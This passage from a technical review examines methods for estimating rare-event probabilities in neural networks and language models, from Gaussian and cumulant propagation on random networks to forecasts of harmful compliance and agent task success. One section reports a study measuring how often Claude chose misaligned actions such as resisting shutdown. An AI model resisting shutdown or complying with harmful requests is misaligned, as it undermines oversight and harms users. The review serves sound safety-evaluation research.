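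In theory, the estimates could err in either direction, so the upward bias needs an explanation specific to these networks. Parulekar and Liu attribute it to the structure of language-model activations, which they describe as heavy-tailed and dominated by outliers. They argue that this structure can remain after whitening and distort the recombined activations.

The research on outliers supports this explanation only indirectly. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes extremely large values at very few tokens, and distinguishes them from features that are large across many tokens. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the massive values occur at a single token position and change little between inputs. A value that hardly changes between inputs has no heavy tail over the input distribution, and subtracting the mean removes most of it.

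*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) is closer to the setting of these estimators because it concerns the last layer. It reports coordinates that are extreme for most inputs, and finds that they generally help the model predict frequent words. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that outliers in layer outputs diminish in the final layers. Tail estimation, however, depends on how a coordinate varies across inputs, and a coordinate that is usually extreme compared with other coordinates may still have an ordinary distribution around its own mean. The ablation on hex tokens tests this variation more directly than any of these findings.

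Heavy tails alone also don't explain why the estimates are too high. If the two pieces of an activation tended to be extreme together, and producing the target token required both to be extreme, recombining them would give an underestimate. Some other feature must therefore make recombined activations reach the accepting region too often.

The independence method may overestimate the probability because the target token's logit must exceed those of 48,261 other tokens. An input that produces an extreme first piece may also produce an unusual second piece, which raises the logits of other tokens. The independence method can instead pair the extreme first piece with an ordinary second piece from another input, so the other logits stay low. The overestimate would then arise as it did in the shared-scale example, which needed one large value and one near zero.

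Normalisation may also contribute, though this is a conjecture. The independence method uses activations from after the final normalisation layer, which gives every activation the same length before any learned rescaling. As in the fixed-length example, a large value in one direction limits how large the others can be. Recombination doesn't enforce this limit, so it can create activations longer than any real one. One reason to doubt this explanation is that extra length alone can't move an activation into the accepting region. Multiplying an activation by a positive number multiplies all its logits by the same number, so the highest logit stays the highest. Normalisation would have to affect the estimate by changing how often activations point towards that region.

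More generally, some recombined activations may not correspond to any possible input. Parulekar and Liu note that this problem affects every method that works in activation space, including their own. Counting impossible activations can only raise the estimate, but a method may also miss possible ones, so the net effect is uncertain. An experiment could test these explanations by checking which combinations fall in the accepting region and how they differ from activations that really produce the token.

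### Noise in the measured probabilities

The rerun used the benchmark's reference probabilities, which contain sampling noise. Their relative standard error is about 48 per cent at a probability of 10^-9, 15 per cent at 10^-8 and 5 per cent at 10^-7. More than a fifth of the tokens appeared fewer than 20 times.

This noise is too small to explain the main results. For a token that appeared five times, it is about 0.19 orders of magnitude, whereas the methods' errors vary between tokens by 0.6 orders of magnitude or more. The noise also makes the reference values for the rarest tokens slightly too high on average, because the benchmark includes only tokens that appeared at least five times, and some reached that threshold by appearing more often than expected. A token with a true probability of 3 × 10^-10, for example, has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching it. This bias makes the independence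 method's overestimates look smaller than they are.

Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparisons after removing tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, and then fewer than 50 times. Splitting no longer consistently performed best at α = 1.5, especially on the two-layer model. It still performed best when they gave more weight to the rarer remaining tokens, so that advantage does not come only from the noisiest reference values.

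They also divided the tokens into five groups by frequency. The table gives the average loss at α = 1.5 for three of these groups, listing splitting first and the independence method second.

| Measured probability | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^-9 to 5 × 10^-9 | 18 / 139 | 18 / 108 | 19 / 95 |
| About 10^-8 to 5 × 10^-8 | 16 / 73 | 21 / 51 | 12 / 45 |
| Above about 5 × 10^-7 | 13 / 14 | 89 / 15 | 31 / 10 |

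In the middle row, where the reference values are accurate to within about 14 per cent, splitting still has a much lower loss on every model. For the most common tokens, the independence method has a lower loss than splitting on the two larger models. Part of this change comes from how the loss is defined, because ε reduces the penalty for underestimates less as the true probability rises. An estimate of zero has a loss of about 30 when the true probability is 10^-9, but more than 3,000 when it is 10^-5. The independence method's loss also falls by a factor of seven to ten from the rarest group to the most common, which is consistent with the smaller overestimates that the scatter plots show for more common tokens.

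## Calculations on random networks

The sources of the Gaussian approximation's error are easier to trace in random multilayer perceptrons than in trained language models, because training shapes a model's weights in ways nobody fully understands. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates linear layers, which multiply the activations by a matrix of weights, with a simple nonlinear function that acts on each value separately. In the networks discussed here, the weights are independent Gaussian draws, the inputs come from a known Gaussian distribution, and the nonlinear function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers can therefore study how the error depends on the network's width (the number of units per layer) and depth (the number of layers).

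### Random weights and random inputs

Most theorems about random networks concern how the output on a fixed input varies when we redraw the weights. Low-probability estimation instead concerns how the output varies between inputs when the weights are fixed.

A network's output distribution over random weights can look completely different from its output distribution over random inputs. Suppose a network takes a single number x, passes it through n ReLU units with random weights, and adds up the results with random output weights. If we fix x = 1 and redraw the weights, the output approaches a Gaussian as n grows. If we instead fix the weights and draw x from a Gaussian, the output is ax for positive x and b|x| for negative x, where a and b depend on the weights. This output is never Gaussian, however wide the network. In about a quarter of such networks, a and b are both positive, so the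 output is never negative.

When the input has many dimensions, the output is usually close to Gaussian over inputs too, but each unit has its own mean and variance. Consider a very wide network whose weights have variance 2/n and whose inputs are standard Gaussian. After three ReLU layers, a unit's mean over inputs is typically about 1.1 above or below zero, and its standard deviation over inputs is about 0.89. A unit with a mean of 1.1 exceeds 3 on about 1.6 per cent of inputs, and one with a mean of −1.1 on about two inputs in a million. The distribution over random weights gives only the average of such probabilities across networks, about 1.7 per cent, but an auditor needs the probability for the particular network being audited.

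### Carrying a Gaussian through the layers

Layer-by-layer propagation starts with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. A linear layer with weight matrix W turns them into

Wμ and WΣWᵀ,

which is exact for any distribution. The ReLU step requires an assumption about shape. If a unit's value before the ReLU is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, its mean after the ReLU is

mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s),

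and its mean square is

(m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. These give the new variance. To leading order, the covariance between two units is the old covariance multiplied by Φ(m/s) for each unit. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive exact formulas for these covariances as well. The algorithm then treats the result as Gaussian and moves on to the next layer.

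The last step introduces the error. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit is standard Gaussian, its output has mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584. The true output is zero half the time and otherwise follows the positive half of the input distribution.

| Event | True probability | Gaussian with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Output below 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Output above 1 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
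| Output above 2 | 0.023 | 0.0031 |
| Output above 3 | 1.3 × 10^-3 | 4.2 × 10^-6 |
| Output above 6 | 9.9 × 10^-10 | 4.2 × 10^-22 |

The replacement is accurate to within 5 per cent at a threshold of 1 but too low by a factor of about two trillion at a threshold of 6. It also gives a probability of 25 per cent to negative outputs, which the unit can't produce.

The next linear layer removes most of this non-Gaussianity, because each of its units adds up many ReLU outputs with random weights. If 256 such outputs were independent, their weighted sum would typically have a skewness of about 0.025 in magnitude and an excess kurtosis of about 0.028. It would look Gaussian in any ordinary sample. However, by Cramér's first correction, even this skewness changes the tail probability at six standard deviations by a factor of about 2.4, upward or downward depending on the weights. The excess kurtosis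 is always positive here, so on its own it makes the Gaussian estimate too low in both tails.

Kuang and Lin give an example of a network without such averaging. A hidden unit outputs 2 if a standard Gaussian input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its mean and variance are both 1. The output unit fires if the hidden value exceeds 3, which never happens, but Gaussian propagation gives this event a probability of 2.3 per cent. If we lower the threshold to 1.9, the approximation instead underestimates the probability, giving 18 per cent when the true value is 50 per cent.

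Kuang and Lin also prove that their method's error shrinks quickly as the input variance goes to zero, but they measure error using functions of the output whose first four derivatives are bounded. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 when a rare event occurs doesn't have bounded derivatives, so their theorem doesn't bound the error in the event's probability.

### Cumulant propagation

Cumulant propagation keeps some of the information about a distribution's shape that Gaussian propagation discards. Christiano and colleagues introduced it in 2022. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in May 2026, develops it for random networks. Wilson Wu, one of its lead authors, is a different person from the Wu of Wu and Hilton.

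The algorithm tracks all joint cumulants up to some order K. With K = 2 it is the Gaussian method just described. With K = 3 it also tracks the third-order cumulant of every group of three units. It can again compute the effect of a linear layer on the cumulants exactly, but the computation and memory required rise steeply with K. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries and a table of fourth-order cumulants has 4.3 billion, though many are duplicates.

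To carry cumulants through a ReLU, the algorithm writes the ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on). These are uncorrelated when x is standard Gaussian, so cutting off the sum leaves the best polynomial approximation for Gaussian inputs. A combinatorial formula expresses each cumulant after the ReLU in terms of the cumulants before it. For example, the mean after the ReLU includes corrections for how heavy the input's tails are.

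The algorithm has to cut this formula off somewhere, and the details matter. For two ReLU units with standard Gaussian inputs and covariance ρ, the covariance of the outputs is

0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + ….

At width 256, ρ is typically about 1/16 for two different units, so the first term is accurate to about 2 per cent. But for a unit's covariance with itself, ρ = 1, and the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.34. The ARC team therefore calculates such repeated terms separately, using powers of the ReLU. If K is odd, the algorithm also tracks a single number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. Without these two changes, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider.

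Wilson Wu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed depth, the mean squared error of the full algorithm is at most on the order of 1/n^K for a network of width n. The best version reaches a given small error with about n times fewer operations than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions rather than the ReLU, and the error is an average over random networks. The proof also bounds only the absolute error in the expected output, and does not bound the relative error in a small probability.

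The experiments used ReLU networks and about 17 billion samples to measure the true means. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, the advantage was between 10-fold and 100-fold in most settings. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms often did worse than sampling, which the researchers attribute largely to an inefficient implementation.

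### Threshold events

To test the method on rare events, Wilson Wu and colleagues took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function. This function outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its expected output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. They used 205 random seeds and sorted the true probabilities into seven groups, each covering a factor of ten.

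They ran cumulant propagation with K = 3 and compared it with four alternatives:

- sampling, with 5,695 samples, which takes a similar number of operations
- Gaussian extrapolation, which measures the mean and variance from samples and reads the probability off the Gaussian tail
- cumulant extrapolation, which also measures the third cumulant from samples
- always answering zero

Sampling becomes worse than estimating zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695, or about 2 × 10^-4. At probabilities around 2 × 10^-6, cumulant propagation still had a relative error of under 30 per cent, and it remained the best method down to nearly 2 × 10^-8. Cumulant extrapolation came second below 2 × 10^-4, followed by Gaussian extrapolation.

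These calculations are a cleaner test of the Gaussian approximation than the language-model benchmark because nobody adjusted the estimates afterwards. In the benchmark, Wu and Hilton fitted the Gaussian formula to known probabilities. On the random networks, the Gaussian estimates were about as inaccurate when the researchers calculated the mean and variance by cumulant propagation as when they used sampling. Most of the error therefore came from the missing third and higher cumulants, and little came from noise in the mean and variance.

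Adding the third cumulant helped, but at low enough probabilities no method did much better than an estimate of zero. The theory of sums suggests a reason, because for a single unit, including the third cumulant amounts to adding the first Edgeworth correction. Deep in the tail, the corrected probability can still be far too small, or even negative.

The published errors don't show whether the Gaussian estimates were too high or too low. Each error is the root mean squared error for a group divided by the group's root mean squared probability. Under this measure, an estimate that is a thousandth of the true probability has an error of 99.9 per cent, almost the same as the 100 per cent error of an estimate of zero, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 900 per cent. The Gaussian method had a smaller error than always estimating zero over part of the range, so its estimates there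 can't all have been more than twice the true value, but many could have been far too low.

### Depth and the estimation challenge

Each layer's approximation becomes the next layer's input, so errors build up with depth. Wilson Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements at width 256 roughly follow this pattern. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth, and with eight hidden layers, cumulant propagation did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimates worse. The threshold experiments used only four hidden layers, so they don't show how quickly rare-event estimates worsen with depth.

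ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows" when it announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a 2026 contest run with AIcrowd. Contestants must estimate the average value of each unit in a random ReLU network, given the network's weights and a limited number of operations. The warm-up round used width 256 and eight hidden layers. Phase 1 kept the width and raised the depth to 32, and Phase 2 used width 1,024 and depth 16. If the conjecture holds, the mean squared error of second-order Gaussian propagation is about 64 times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1.

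Some evidence of that method's bias comes from contestants' write-ups, which are not peer-reviewed. In Phase 2, the contestant report *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) combined a form of covariance propagation, weighted at 75 per cent, with sampling, weighted at 25 per cent. On 100 public test networks, the combination scored 24.85 per cent better than the baseline. If the baseline is propagation alone and the two errors are unrelated, these figures imply that propagation had about a third of the mean squared error of sampling. Propagation gives the same answer every time on a given network, so all of its error is bias, and repeating the calculation can't reduce it.

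Phase 1 contestants tried different ways around the problem. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), produced with the help of an AI model, adds a calibration to the chain of moments. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a contestant with the username skibidi toilet (2026), uses the fact that doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its output. This splits the average exactly into a constant for the input's length and an integral over its direction, which the entry evaluates numerically.

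These results all concern means. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* specifies that contestants predict expected values, "not probabilities", and are scored by mean squared error in the final layer. A method could score very well and still estimate tails poorly. For a unit with a Gaussian distribution, an error of 0.01 standard deviations in the mean changes the probability beyond six standard deviations by about 6 per cent. But if the mean is exactly right and the Gaussian ignores a skewness of 0.1, that probability is wrong by a factor of about 37, according to Cramér's first correction. The contest shows how bias in the first two moments builds up with depth, and this bias would add to any error in the shape of the tail.

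### Theorems on Gaussian limits

Many theorems prove that wide random networks are approximately Gaussian, which may seem to support a Gaussian tail estimate. *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (Apollonio, De Canditiis and colleagues, 2023) bounds the difference between a finite-width network's output and a Gaussian, including for deep networks. One measure it uses is the convex distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same convex set. This measure seems well suited to language models because the set of final activations that lead to a given target token is convex.

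The convex distance, like the Berry–Esseen bound, limits only absolute error. If the distance is 0.01 and the Gaussian probability of the target region is 10^-9, the true probability could be anything from zero to just over 0.01.

A network would have to be extremely wide for such a bound to help. For one hidden layer of n ReLU units with small biases, a related bound by Apollonio and colleagues limits the error in any tail probability to about 2.24/√n. This is 0.14 at width 256, and reducing it to 10^-9 would take about 5 × 10^18 units. In *Quantitative CLTs in deep neural networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues improve the rate from 1/√n to 1/n for smooth enough settings, and show that 1/n can't be improved further for the total variation and Wasserstein distances taken together. Even at that rate, an error of 10^-9 would require on the order of a billion units if the constant were close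 to 1.

These theorems also fix the input and randomise the weights, so even a tight bound would not give the probability that an auditor needs.

The same setting does allow a direct look at how depth affects the tail. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, study a single unit in a ReLU network of width 100 with one fixed input. Given the previous layer's activations, every unit in a layer is exactly Gaussian over the random weights, but they all share a variance that depends on those activations. This is another example of a shared scale. It gives the unit at layer ℓ an excess kurtosis of

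3[(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1],

or 0.31 at layer 2, 0.65 at layer 4 and 1.43 at layer 8. Heavy tails therefore grow with depth, and a Gaussian with the correct variance underestimates extreme values.

Nica and Ortmann add a fourth-cumulant correction to the Gaussian and prove that it reduces the total variation distance from order 1/n to order 1/n². This is a large improvement in absolute error, but the corrected distribution can still greatly underestimate the probability of rare events. At layer 8, a rough calculation from the same shared-variance description gives a probability of about 3 × 10^-5 that the unit exceeds six standard deviations. The Gaussian gives 10^-9, and the corrected distribution gives 7 × 10^-8. The correction raises the Gaussian estimate by a factor of about 70, but the result is still about 400 times too low.

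### From random to trained networks

A Gaussian approximation may be more accurate for a network with random weights than for a trained one. In a random network, each unit sums the outputs of hundreds of others with small, unrelated weights, so no single unit dominates and most of the non-Gaussian shape averages out. Training can produce a unit that responds to something specific and a next layer that relies on that unit, which can weaken this averaging.

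Suppose a trained unit outputs 1 on one input in a million and 0 otherwise, and the next layer triggers a harmful output whenever the value exceeds 0.5. The unit's mean is 10^-6 and its standard deviation is 0.001, so the threshold is about 500 standard deviations above the mean. Gaussian propagation would give the harmful output a probability of about 10^-54,000, although the true probability is 10^-6. Adding third- or fourth-order cumulants would not fix the estimate, because each correction is multiplied by a Gaussian density that is just as small. Other learned structure could cause an overestimate, such as when two units never fire together but the approximation assigns a positive probability to their doing so.

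ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that some higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can matter much more after training, and that an algorithm that tracks only the lowest orders would miss them. In a small experiment, their only one with training, the team used the propagated estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training with a similar number of operations per step. Wilson Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting point.

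ARC compares its results to the base case of a proof by induction, where training is the inductive step and still has to be worked out. It proposes giving the algorithm "advice" about which higher-order deviations to track, and updating that advice at each step of training. Wilson Wu and colleagues expect this to require access to the network's training history. An auditor with only the finished weights might therefore be unable to use the method, even if it can be made to work.

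## Measurements on larger language models and agents

Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by brute force on small models. Doing the same for a model that writes whole responses, or for an agent that takes dozens of steps, would take far more computation. Researchers who study larger models have therefore checked their estimates mostly on events with probabilities above 10^-5. They also use different estimators, none of which fits a Gaussian to a network's activations. Each estimator still requires an assumption about unsampled outcomes. In the two studies that measured the direction of the error, the simplest assumption usually produced underestimates.

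### Products of milestones

An agent is a language model combined with software that prompts it repeatedly and lets it use tools. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a long task into milestones and estimating the agent's chance of completing it as a product:

P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

Like the splitting method, this needs far fewer runs than counting. If each of five milestones has a 10 per cent chance, the probability of completing the whole task is 10^-5. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the relative standard error of the product is about 67 per cent. Counting would need about 220,000 full runs to reach the same error.

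Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks, using agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They made 100 attempts at each milestone, starting each attempt from a run that had passed the previous milestone. For comparison, they ran each task 100 times from start to finish. The table shows four of the tasks.

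| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs that passed every milestone in order | Full runs with a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a script | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Solve puzzles hidden in folders | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Calculate a volume of freon | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Debug a program | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

All ten estimates were below the share of full runs with a correct final answer. For seven tasks, that share was also above the estimate's 97.5 per cent upper limit. For most tasks, the share was at most twice the estimate. For the script task it was 30 times the estimate, but that share comes from three successes in 100 runs, which are compatible with a true rate from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent.

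These errors arose because agents also reached correct answers by skipping milestones or taking them in a different order. The method gives those routes a probability of zero, which can only lower the estimate. In the folder task, 79 runs succeeded, but only 46 followed the prescribed route. Højmark and colleagues expect the error to be worse for complex tasks, such as debugging a large codebase, because these have more possible routes. Multiplying the probabilities did not cause the errors. Each factor is conditional on the previous milestone, so the product allows for dependence between milestones, and it agreed well with the share of runs that passed every milestone in order. Only the script task fell outside its interval on that measure.

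Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method, in which a human expert helps the agent through tasks it rarely completes alone. At each step, the expert goes through possible next actions, from most to least likely under the model, and picks the first that would make progress. Picking the i-th action multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even the first action halves it, so the estimate for a task with ten trivial steps can't exceed about 0.001. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks. On a task that involved repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded in 96 per cent of full runs, but the estimate was 0.4 per cent.

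These experiments used models that are now old, but the problem of missing routes doesn't depend on the model. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines the statistical guarantee instead. It reanalyses a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four milestones. The published upper limit on the chance of completing the task was below one in 2,700. This is a Bayesian credible bound, which depends on prior assumptions about each milestone and doesn't limit how often the procedure would be wrong for a fixed true probability. The paper develops certificates that limit this error rate, but applying them here requires assuming that an agent placed at a milestone behaves like one that reached it by itself.

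### Extreme-value forecasts

A developer may want to know how a model will behave over 90,000 queries after testing it on only 1,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability p as the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates the upper tail of p across queries.

They first convert p into a score,

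ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Their assumption is that the share of queries with a score above ψ falls exponentially once ψ is large, so that

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

The motivation comes from extreme-value theory, in which the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions. The Gumbel distribution, one of the three, has a tail of this form. Jones and colleagues fit the straight line to only the ten highest scores in the test.

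For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^-4. The tenfold increase in the number of queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line means that each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 10^-2.7, or 0.2 per cent, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^-1.8, or 1.7 per cent.

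For comparison, Jones and colleagues use a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They call it log-normal because −ln p then has a log-normal distribution. In the example, a normal curve through the same two points gives 0.7 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000 queries, a little under half the straight line's forecast. The methods differ much more on the share of queries that produce the behaviour at least half the time. The straight line gives about 4 × 10^-10, and the normal curve gives about 8 × 10^-16, which is 500,000 times lower.

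Extreme-value theory does not determine which of these forecasts is right. The maximum of normal variables also approaches a Gumbel distribution, but slowly, and until then the tail is thinner than a straight line implies. The straight line would therefore overestimate the risk if the scores were normal, and underestimate it if their tail were heavier than exponential.

Jones and colleagues compared the two fits on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using up to 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under about 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and measured how likely it was to choose a misaligned action,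 such as resisting shutdown. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value fit | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topics: elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous topics: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous topics: chance of at least one target output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
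| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50 per cent | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The normal fit underestimated the score of the riskiest query on dangerous topics in 72 per cent of forecasts, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value fit. For individual multiple-choice questions, the figures were around 90 per cent and 24 per cent. As in the worked example, moderate underestimates of the highest scores led to extreme underestimates of how many queries pass a threshold. Parulekar and Liu also found underestimates with a Gaussian prior on hex inputs, although they were studying an activation rather than a score for each query.

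When Jones and colleagues combined each system prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods had similar errors. The extreme-value fit made some large errors. Its forecasts for the riskiest query on dangerous topics were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

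A smaller experiment sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a relevant keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the elicitation probabilities had to be high enough to measure with 100 to 500 samples per query. In all the experiments, the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution. A new kind of attack would violate that assumption, and it would not show up in the ten highest scores from the old queries.

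### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers can often obtain a version of a model with weaker safety training, in which harmful responses are common. In a 2026 method called Logit Path Extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri use this less safe version to estimate how often the original model complies with a single harmful request. They sample responses from a weighted average of the two models' logits, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the less safe version. They measure the compliance rate at values of α where it is below 50 per cent but still high enough to observe, fit a straight line to its logarithm, and extend the line to α = 1, which corresponds to the original model.

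If complying depended only on a single choice between two tokens, the log-odds of complying would be exactly linear in α, so the log of a small compliance rate would be nearly linear. A real response involves many tokens, so this argument only makes the pattern plausible. Pernice and Aranguri caution that the relation is empirical and may not hold in other settings.

The extrapolation could underestimate the true rate if a model has two ways to comply. Suppose that the first has a probability of 10^(−8α) and the second 10^(−3−2α). With 100 samples at each α, the fit would use values of α up to about 0.25, where the first has a probability of 1 per cent and the second only 0.03 per cent. The fitted line would therefore mostly reflect the first and give a rate of 10^-8 for the original model (α = 1), while the true rate would be 10^-5. The line would instead overestimate the rate if, for instance,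 compliance dropped more steeply near the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, using requests from a standard set of 200 harmful prompts. They selected requests that the model refused 100 times out of 100, then sampled 100,000 responses to each to see whether it ever complied. Their method was as good as plain sampling at separating requests with at least one compliant response from those with none, and it used up to 30 times fewer samples.

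This test measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its estimates are. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Dividing every estimate by a thousand would leave the score unchanged, so it shows neither the size nor the direction of the error. The method also outperformed importance sampling, but that baseline used the less safe model without adjusting it to improve the estimates.

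### Importance sampling over completions

Angell and colleagues estimate the same kind of probability without assuming a shape for the tail. They fix a prompt, sample k complete responses x₁, …, x_k from an altered version of the model that is more likely to respond harmfully, and calculate

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h is 1 if a judge model rates the response harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the response's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered model, called the proposal. The proposal is adjusted to stay close to the original model, because very uneven weights p/q make the estimate noisy.

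Angell and colleagues applied this method to 313 harmful requests and five open models with one to about fourteen billion parameters. With argmax decoding, which gives a single response per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they used plain sampling to draw 10,000 responses to each request, the model produced at least one harmful response to 74 per cent of them. Importance sampling with 500 to 1,000 responses generally matched the rates from these 10,000, although the main results appear as plots and the text gives neither the average error nor its direction.

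The formula is correct on average, provided that the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original model can. In a single run, however, it counts any kind of failure that it doesn't sample as zero. Suppose that a model has two kinds of harmful response:

| | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 10^-6 | 0.1 |
| Second kind | 10^-5 | 10^-7 |

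The true probability of harm is 1.1 × 10^-5. In 9,999 out of 10,000 runs, the 1,000 samples include about 100 responses of the first kind and none of the second, so the estimate is about 10^-6, which is 11 times too low. In the remaining run, a single response of the second kind has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.1. The average over all runs is correct, but almost every run underestimates the risk. As with the splitting method, agreement between repeated runs would not reveal the problem.

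Angell and colleagues blend the original model's token probabilities into the proposal so that it can produce every response. This prevents bias in the long-run average, but a response can still be too unlikely to appear in 1,000 samples. They also use the standard cross-entropy method to choose the proposal based on harmful responses they have already sampled, so kinds of failure missing from those samples don't affect the choice.

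Engineers encountered this problem in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars before language models were widely used. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) reports that the cross-entropy method produces systematic, undetected underestimates when its proposal is a single Gaussian. A Gaussian has one centre and can miss failures located elsewhere. Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods had a similar weakness on the small-model benchmark, where they often returned zero.

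Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, combine samples from several proposals, each tilted to a different degree towards extreme values, so that together they cover the whole range. Their model has only about eight million parameters, but they study whole completions. The model writes children's stories, and the rare event is a continuation that is very hard to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. They generated about four million completions by plain sampling and a similar number of tokens by their own method, which let them measure densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could.

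The distribution of readability was strongly non-Gaussian, which Dorman and colleagues say makes rare outcomes more likely. A Gaussian fit would therefore underestimate their probability, though the paper doesn't report by how much. Dorman and colleagues attribute the shape to dependence between successive tokens. Many of the hardest completions to read repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times rather than telling a complicated story. The model gave these strings a fairly high probability once they had begun, although nothing like them appears in children's stories. A distribution fitted to ordinary completions would capture little of this behaviour.

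### Checking estimates below 10^-5

All the checks become weaker as the event becomes rarer. If a harmful response appears once in 10,000 samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true probability runs from about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4, a range of more than two orders of magnitude. An estimate that is ten times too low could still fall within that interval.

| Study | Reference measurement | Rarest event it can detect | Direction of error |
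|---|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues | 100 full runs per task | About 1 run in 100 | Too low on all ten tasks |
| Jones and colleagues | Up to 100,000 queries per topic | About 1 query in 100,000 | Normal fit usually too low, extreme-value fit more often too high |
| Pernice and Aranguri | 100,000 responses per request | About 10^-5 | Not reported |
| Angell and colleagues | 10,000 responses per request | About 10^-4 | Not stated |

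Angell and colleagues also exclude requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 samples, so their comparison doesn't cover the rarest failures. As on the small-model benchmark, this selection inflates the remaining reference values. A request with a true probability of 10^-5 has about a 10 per cent chance of producing a harmful response in 10,000 samples. If it does, the measured rate is at least 10^-4, and an accurate estimate would appear at least ten times too low.

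The judge adds an error that more samples can't remove. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, an event with a true probability of 10^-6 will appear about a hundred times as common as it is. If it misses a particular kind of harm, the estimate and the reference measurement will both be too low, since they use the same judge.

More computing would make it possible to measure smaller probabilities. Measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within about 30 per cent takes 10^10 responses, or 10^12 tokens if each response is 100 tokens long. Dorman and colleagues cite about 10^15 tokens a month for Google's models. At that rate, a company could process 10^12 tokens in under an hour, but this would check only one prompt, and only for short responses.

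Without such a check, a very small estimate depends on the method's assumptions. Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4 responds harmfully to one request with probability 5.0 × 10^-12 and to a paraphrase of it with probability 1.5 × 10^-3. Both estimates could be right, since wording can greatly change how a model responds, but the proposal distribution could also have missed the responses that make the first request risky. Seeing no harmful response in 10,000 samples would rule out only probabilities above about 3 × 10^-4, which is 60 million times the first estimate.

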